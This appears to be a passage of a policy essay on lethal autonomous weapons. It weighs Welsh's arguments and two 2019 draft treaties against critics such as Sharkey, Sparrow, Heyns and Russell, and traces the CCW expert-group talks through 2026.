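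Sharkey's point about proportionality has held up better. He separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. Suppose a school with 200 children is near the target. Good software might select a bomb that kills 50 children instead of 200, but greater precision doesn't settle the hard problem of whether the target is worth those 50 deaths.

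Sparrow concedes more about robots' abilities than Sharkey does. There are few civilians in anti-submarine warfare or air-to-air combat, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Sparrow thinks machines might be more reliable than people in such settings, although they could still fail to recognize that a crippled ship is no longer a threat or that a soldier lying in the grass is wounded. The precision argument is therefore strongest at sea and in the air, although Welsh illustrates it with an example about houses.

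Heyns gives the best argument for using a robot in a house. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether the person in the doorway is a fighter may shoot at once. A robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. It doesn't need a definition of a civilian to do that, but its owner must be willing to lose some robots. Armies already accept such losses in bomb disposal. They would be harder to accept if the robots were expensive or if soldiers were following close behind.

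Welsh's last example is a safe zone for refugees. Welsh suggests that robots could have helped to prevent massacres like those at Srebrenica and in Rwanda, with little risk to the peacekeepers supervising them. Existing air defences could stop some bombing, and sentry guns could watch a perimeter. But in Rwanda many of the killers were neighbours of the people they killed, and it would have been hard for a sentry gun to tell them apart. Peacekeepers were also present at both massacres, and the governments that sent them were unwilling to fight. Robots would have made it less dangerous to intervene, which might have persuaded some of those governments, but someone would still have had to order the intervention.

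### The mines at Fort McAllister

Welsh denies that letting a machine choose whom to kill crosses a new moral line. When General Sherman's Union troops stormed Fort McAllister in Georgia in 1864, buried "torpedoes" (landmines) killed several of them. Welsh argues that the fundamental choice to leave targeting to a mechanism is the same when the mechanism is a computer with more variables. Sherman entertained the Confederate commander, Major Anderson, at dinner and did not treat him as a war criminal.

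The dinner is weak evidence about what people thought of the mines, because Sherman could be courteous to an officer and still loathe the weapon. In his memoirs, he recalled that a buried shell had taken an officer's foot a few days earlier. Sherman called this "not war, but murder" and wrote that he had made Confederate prisoners dig up the remaining shells.

States then banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, as Welsh mentions in the article. The precedent supports both sides, since people have long delegated killing to mechanisms, but most governments eventually agreed to stop using mines of this kind. Toby Walsh made a similar point against Galliott, noting that anti-personnel mines existed before the ban and that states have since destroyed 46 million of them.

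Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, wrote that states banned mines partly because of the belief that machines, having neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death. But Heyns also listed the mine ban among treaties against weapons with indiscriminate effects, and that was the more prominent reason. A mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and it keeps working long after the war ends. The 1997 treaty did not ban naval or anti-vehicle mines, although they also select their victims mechanically. Welsh could fairly say that the extra variables are meant to fix the fault for which states banned the mine. This defence works only if the variables do fix it, so the landmine argument depends on the precision argument.

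### Dignity and respect

Heyns divided the debate into two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?", and complained that most people stop at the first. In the 2013 report, Heyns had asked readers to assume that machines could obey the law and would save lives overall. It might still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill, even enemy soldiers, because a human being ought to make that decision and bear the burden of each death. If so, Heyns wrote, nothing else could justify using the machines.

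Welsh's own theory could support this conclusion, because tiered utility puts fairness first. If it is unfair to a person to be killed on a machine's decision, a robot that applied the tiers strictly should refuse to kill anyone on its own decision, however many people that would save. Welsh could reply, as in the trolley case, that a soldier has accepted the risk of being killed. That is plausible for a volunteer but less so for a conscript, and it doesn't apply to a civilian who dies in a proportionate attack.

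Ordinary warfare is also a problem for Heyns's argument, because the law lets commanders attack people as members of a category, such as enemy troops, without considering them one by one. Gunners who shell a distant trench don't deliberate about each man in it. Heyns has a better point about mercy. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, and a machine designed only to meet the legal minimum never would. An engineer could program some leniency, but would have to foresee when it would be appropriate.

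Sparrow examines the idea of respect more closely, starting with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat people as persons, which requires some relationship between attacker and target. If the robot makes the decision, nobody has that relationship with the person it kills. But the robot may be only a tool, like a cruise missile, in which case the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. Sparrow accepts that many autonomous weapons will be tools in this sense, and that an officer can use one without knowing who will die.

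Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings, and Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill as expressing similar contempt. Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics might like. It also makes the case temporary, since people who grow used to armed robots may stop feeling insulted by them.

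Heyns and Welsh disagree less than the language of dignity suggests. By 2017 Heyns had rejected a ban on all autonomy in weapons, and objected only where humans had lost meaningful control. If approving the class of target in advance counts as meaningful control, Heyns and Welsh could permit many of the same weapons.

### Cheap weapons

Russell thinks both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy. People who claim that autonomous weapons will protect civilians assume that armies will use them much as they use drones today. If more people use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack is more precise. For example, if a machine kills half as many civilians per attack as a human crew would, but its owner launches three times as many attacks, civilian deaths go up by 50%.

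Armies may not insist on precision anyway. Russell observes that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, but that a weapon that works 80% of the time meets military standards, and a commander worried about failure can send three of them.

Russell most fears a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because none needs a human supervisor, a small group could release them all at once. Their precision would let the group program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Welsh wrote in 2017 that armies were developing AI weapons for "precise destruction", not mass destruction, but a large enough swarm could cause both.

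Welsh replied to the arms-race argument in 2015 by saying that the AI arms race began in the 1940s and has never stopped. That may be true of military computing in general, but it doesn't show that governments can't keep one kind of weapon out of mass production, as they have tried to do with biological weapons. In the 2017 article, Welsh accepted that robots could commit genocide if used badly and prevent it if used well. This argument depends on who holds the weapons, so Welsh needs to explain how to keep them from everyone else, and doesn't do so in either article.

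Galliott did address this, claiming that UN bans are virtually useless because "bad guys" ignore them. Toby Walsh replied that stigma has limited the use of weapons such as chemical weapons and cluster munitions, even though some states have broken or never joined the bans on them. Russell also describes a compromise that would set a minimum size for autonomous weapons, ruling out small anti-personnel swarms but letting the great powers keep their submarines and tanks. It has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell considers the compromise better than nothing, but expects manufacturers to press against the limit and a black market to develop.

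### What evidence from war could show

Neither Welsh's two articles nor Russell's essay compares civilian deaths from autonomous attacks with those from similar attacks by people. Russell does describe one early use in combat. A 2021 UN report found that Turkish Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The Kargu-2 is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive.

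The Libyan case is a poor test of precision. The phrase "remotely engaged" leaves it unclear how autonomously the machines operated, and the targets Russell described were combatants. Russell says that attacking them while they were in full retreat broke the rule of military necessity, but soldiers who retreat without surrendering generally remain lawful targets. The case better supports the worry about proliferation, since the drones reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo.

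More recent wars can show how widely armies use such weapons, but it is much harder to show that autonomy has spared civilians. Deaths per strike might fall because commanders used the weapons on easier targets, such as vehicles on open ground, or because of better cameras or smaller warheads, which would help a human operator just as much. A fair comparison would match attacks by target, place and weapon, and would count the attacks that happened only because autonomous weapons made them cheap.

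Armies hold most of the records such a study would need. In 2013 Heyns suggested that states could fit autonomous weapons with recorders and review the footage after every lethal use. The footage would supply some of the hard data Welsh asked for in 2015, if armies let outsiders see it.

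## Where Welsh would draw the legal line: two draft treaties

In 2019, after following the UN talks in Geneva for several years, Welsh published two short drafts of a treaty on autonomous weapons. They differ mainly in whether a human must approve each attack or only the kinds of target a weapon may attack.

### Who writes the rule book

At first the diplomats could not agree on their terms. In *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, Welsh (2015) reported that everyone at that year's meeting accepted that IHL applied to these weapons. Many delegations also supported "meaningful human control", but France found the phrase too vague, and Israel pointed out that some who supported it meant real-time oversight of each attack, while others meant only limits set beforehand. Delegates also disagreed about whether any such weapons existed. Pakistan and Palestine were willing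 to count drones, but Denmark and the Czech Republic said there were none yet.

A year later Welsh sorted the governments into four positions:

- Rely on existing law. Britain argued that IHL had coped with aeroplanes and submarines and would cope with robots.
- Ban weapons that learn. France called a ban premature, but was open to regulating machine learning in weapons that attack without supervision.
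- Ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, even if humans set their rules. The Holy See and 13 other states wanted a human to approve each decision to kill. The Dutch and Swiss replied that a human in the wider loop could be enough.
- Ban remotely piloted drones as well. Pakistan and Palestine would have supported any measure broad enough to do this.

Welsh then restated the proposed bans in terms of who writes the machine's rules. A ban on learning weapons would cover machines that update their own rules for killing. The Holy See's ban would also cover machines that follow rules humans wrote, and a ban on piloted drones would cover machines that leave the decision to a person. This restatement usefully separates the fear that a weapon will become unpredictable from the objection to delegating killing to a machine at all. But it suits older AI programs with written rules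 better than neural networks, which have none.

Welsh offered working definitions in *Regulating autonomous weapons* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, November 2017). Welsh scored weapons by how many of the three critical functions (defining, selecting and engaging targets) they perform alone. A Patriot battery, which only selects targets, is one-third autonomous. A naval mine and a Phalanx gun are two-thirds autonomous. The score is easy to work out but doesn't measure danger, since a mine anchored in a strait and a drone searching for targets across a province would both score two-thirds.

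In that article, Welsh argued for the wider loop mostly on political grounds. Weapons that don't wait for a human would give technologically advanced states a strategic advantage, so those states were more likely to accept a rule that allowed such weapons. Welsh also thought it prudent to involve two or three people where there was time, with one defining the targets and another confirming the attack. Neither of the later drafts requires this.

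### What the two drafts share

The 2019 paper defines weapons by function because, as Welsh puts it, technology is a moving target that changes every calendar quarter. If a treaty named a technique, engineers could switch to another, but an inspector can always ask whether a human or a machine decided what to attack. For the same reason, Welsh does not distinguish "automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones, so the prohibitions and exemptions have to separate old mines from future AI.

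The first three articles are the same in both drafts. Article 1 limits the protocol to weapons used on land, at sea and in the air, and does not regulate autonomy in navigation and refuelling. Article 2 defines the critical functions, activation and the "Responsible Officer". Activation means sending the weapon into combat or switching on its defensive mode. The Responsible Officer is the person, or group of people, who answers for the weapon's configuration, fitness for purpose and state of repair, and for what it does until someone deactivates it.

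Elsewhere Welsh has held designers or their employers responsible for what a robot does. The treaty drafts instead hold responsible whoever accepts the weapon for use. Armies already assign responsibility this way, and the rule would stop a commander from blaming the software. But an officer can check a weapon's settings much more easily than how a contractor trained it. The definition allows for several Responsible Officers, so a state could include an engineer, but the drafts don't require it to.

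Article 3 requires "auditable reasoning", a phrase Welsh took from New Zealand's delegation. The weapon's users must keep time-stamped logs of the data behind its targeting decisions, and an auditor must be able to follow the reasoning. In the commentary, Welsh adds that humans should be able to understand the weapon's targeting policy before they activate it. Welsh admits that this is a serious problem for machine learning. A log could show that a neural network scored an object 0.93 for "tank" without showing why.

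### Draft A and Draft B

Draft A is Welsh's interpretation of what groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted at the time. The weapon may select a target, but a Responsible Officer must confirm each engagement with "a positive act". The draft exempts anti-ship and anti-tank mines, acoustic torpedoes, missiles that home in on radar, and close-in guns that have to fire too fast for a human to approve. An officer must be able to watch such a gun's choices and abort.

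Draft B has no such list. A human must define the classes of target. Before a human activates the weapon, a Responsible Officer must understand those classes, be satisfied that the weapon can comply with IHL, and take responsibility. Once activated, the weapon can select and attack targets on its own.

The table applies both drafts to five of Welsh's examples. The armed drone would carry software, proposed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, that checks each strike against IHL and the rules of engagement before allowing it.

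| Weapon | What it does without a human | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Selects and engages | Permitted by exemption | Permitted |
| Phalanx gun | Selects and engages | Permitted by exemption | Permitted |
| Harpy missile | Selects and engages | Permitted by exemption | Permitted |
| Drone with Arkin's software | Selects and engages | Banned | Permitted |
| Future weapon that makes its own targeting rules | Defines, selects and engages | Banned | Banned |

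The first four weapons do the same things without human involvement, and Draft A separates them only by its exemptions, which mostly protect weapons that armies already have. Draft A would allow the Harpy, an offensive weapon that would attack a radar on a school roof, but ban a drone designed to check for the school. Someone who wants to stop a new kind of weapon from spreading might accept that result, but it is hard to defend as a way of protecting civilians.

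The exemption for close-in guns also has critics. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) objects to letting an attack go ahead unless a human vetoes it, because operators under time pressure suppress their doubts and look for evidence that confirms the machine's output. Its example is a Patriot battery that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. Welsh describes the Patriot as waiting for human confirmation, so a confirmation button may not be much better than a veto when there are only seconds to decide. Welsh had made a similar point in 2017, that the people watching a Phalanx might be distracted, dead or flooded with data. ICRAC would reject Draft B altogether, because it considers autonomy in both selecting and attacking targets unacceptable.

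Draft A also has a drafting error. Article 4.3 requires human confirmation "except as provided for in Article 6", but there is no Article 6, and the exemptions are in Article 5. The error is easy to fix, and the exempt weapons would probably remain exempt anyway, because Article 5 itself either excludes them from the protocol or permits them to fire.

Draft B has a more serious problem with mines. Draft A exempts naval mines from the whole protocol, including the duty to keep logs, but Draft B doesn't. A simple contact mine keeps no log, and a modern mine with a recorder would usually destroy the recorder when it exploded. Read literally, Draft B could make it unlawful to use a weapon that Welsh lists as permitted. One more exemption would solve this, but without it Welsh can't quite claim that Draft B leaves every existing weapon unaffected.

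### Weapons that make their own rules

Draft B bans only one kind of weapon outright, the kind that decides for itself what to attack. Welsh explains this by distinguishing rule-following systems from rule-initiating ones. A rule-following system pursues goals that humans chose, under targeting rules that humans approved. Welsh thinks the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system can express the will of a ship's commander in this way. A rule-initiating system might find its own targeting rules in data, or even adopt goals hostile to humans. Welsh can't see how a commander could be responsible for such a weapon and argues that it may already be illegal. In 2016 Welsh had taken a more permissive view, writing that a learning system like AlphaGo in charge of missiles would not be clearly illegal if it complied with IHL.

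Welsh also cites AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, as evidence that a machine can learn new tactics within fixed rules. It found moves that surprised experts but never broke the rules. But software can check whether a Go move is legal because the rules are exact, and no such check exists for whether an attack would cause "excessive" civilian harm. The comparison works better for limits that a computer can measure, such as a boundary on a map.

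Welsh also doubts that any state has an interest in a weapon that might decide the world would be better off without that state. Nobody would order such a weapon, but armies could easily want a more modest rule-initiating one. For example, if enemy crews begin disguising their tanks as hay barns, a drone that can revise its criteria for identifying tanks during the mission will find more of them. A prohibition would therefore deprive armies of a useful capability, and some of them would resist it.

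The wording of the prohibition is also difficult. Article 4.2 of both drafts forbids "autonomy in the function of defining targeting criteria", yet in the commentary Welsh would allow a "strategic AI" to write the rules if humans could review them. The two are compatible if human review means that the machine was not acting autonomously, but then the prohibition's effect depends on the quality of the review. An AI might propose 4,000 rules and an officer might sign them all in an afternoon. The officer must "understand" the targets, but neither draft includes a test of understanding.

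Article 4.2 may also ban more than Welsh intended. It would prohibit a weapon that works out its own target classes but can't fire until an officer confirms each shot. Because of the officer, this weapon isn't "fully autonomous" by Welsh's definition, and the commentary describes Draft B as banning only weapons that act on their own rules with no human review or intervention. A clearer rule would be that no weapon may attack a class of target that a human has not approved.

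Even that rule leaves a problem with learned categories. Suppose an officer approves the class "tank", and the weapon recognises tanks with a neural network trained on labelled pictures. If the network also responds to large tractors, the weapon will attack those too. Welsh's definitions suggest that the officer defined the target and the machine made a mistake in selecting it, because selection includes confirming that an object fits the criteria. This makes responsibility clear, but the officer has approved little more than a word. If the training defined the target instead, Article 4.2 might ban every weapon with a learned classifier, including many that Draft B is supposed to allow.

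It would probably help to distinguish networks that stop learning before launch from those that continue afterwards. Engineers can finish training a network, test it on tractors, buses and burnt-out vehicles, and then freeze it. An officer who sees the results knows roughly what the weapon will attack, even though nobody has written a definition of a tank. If the network continues to learn after launch, the officer's approval applies to an earlier version of the weapon. Welsh comes close to this distinction by mentioning systems that learn from data they sense "in the wild", but the treaty articles don't include it.

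### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Draft A is no longer a good summary of what campaigners want, because they would now prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Article 36 (2025), a disarmament group named after the clause on weapon reviews, supports this two-tier structure. Campaigners want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but neither of Welsh's drafts has a special rule for such weapons. Under Draft B, an officer could approve "men carrying rifles" as a target class.

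The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues against such weapons in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The ICRC wants other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out buses, because a bus is a lawful target while it carries troops but may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Draft B has no such limit, so it relies on the officer to notice that "bus" is a bad target class.

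It also has no limit on time or area. An officer could approve "tanks" as targets and release a weapon to attack them anywhere in a country for a month. Article 36 (2024) points out that someone who uses a weapon with a general target profile doesn't know which particular objects it will strike, or exactly when and where. The longer and farther the weapon travels, the less anyone can infer about a particular attack from the officer's original approval. Welsh suggests that further articles could cover range and payload, but does not draft them.

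Welsh and the campaigners are close, though, on what the officer should know. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key part of meaningful human control. Draft B similarly requires an officer to understand the target classes, although the campaign doesn't accept that such understanding is enough.

### The expert group's text

The CCW's own attempt at wording took much longer. In 2023 states asked a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking on behalf of 42 countries, told the group that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.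 By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken that view, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a measure very close to Welsh's prohibition. It said that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This handles the tank classifier better than Article 4.2, because it would allow a network that engineers trained before the mission and restrict one that keeps learning during it. But it was weaker in law, because the experts wrote "should" where Welsh had written "prohibited".

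The December draft also contained much that Welsh had left out. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. Welsh defined deactivation and described the ability to deactivate a weapon as a form of human control, but only one of his articles, Draft A's exemption for close-in guns, mentions it as a safeguard.

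The text became weaker as the deadline approached. The July 2026 version still required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The last two resemble Welsh's auditable reasoning. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had removed a disputed paragraph, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the change and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that, in the last 15 hours of talks, American and Russian diplomats had wording deleted that required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

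The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari quotes its definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life without intervention by a human operator. Like Welsh, the experts defined the weapon by what it does. But they replaced "define" with "identify", so a human's choice of target class doesn't take a weapon outside the definition. The chair confirmed, in a United Nations transcript, that a weapon choosing its own targets within a class still counts as autonomous. Most of the weapons that Draft B permits would therefore be autonomous weapons under the experts' definition too, and subject to whatever rules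 states eventually agree.

Sari worries that "operating together" is too loose. In a military network, a sensor may spot a target, a computer may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that isn't a weapon might then need a legal review because it could contribute to an attack. Welsh's drafts would face the same difficulty. If a computer at headquarters writes the target list and sends it to a drone, the drone is only following rules, but it's possible that no human defined the targets. Article 4.2 could still apply, because it prohibits autonomy in a function without specifying which machine performs it.

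Türkiye's statement that evening fits the wider loop almost exactly. Türkiye read the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised in advance, and the references to human control as not requiring constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### What happened to consensus

Welsh expected Draft B to have a better chance of consensus because it would ban nothing that existed, but the talks since then give reason to doubt this. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia saying at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for any "preventive" restrictions or prohibitions. Russia wanted each state to decide how humans should control its weapons. A ban on weapons that don't exist yet is preventive,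 so Russia's objection applies to Draft B as well as to Draft A.

Human Rights Watch argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not reflect all the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations. At the review conference in November, a clear majority of governments at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty.

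Over the last two days the majority gave way repeatedly. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both were gone from the text. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force undecided.

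Russia rejected any mention of prohibitions before anyone had settled what they would be, so a milder prohibition would not have rescued the talks. Nobody put Draft B to the conference, though, and Russia might one day accept a narrow ban in return for something it wants. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as most governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Draft B gives up a lot to win over the states that build these weapons, so a majority that went ahead without those states would have less reason to settle for it.
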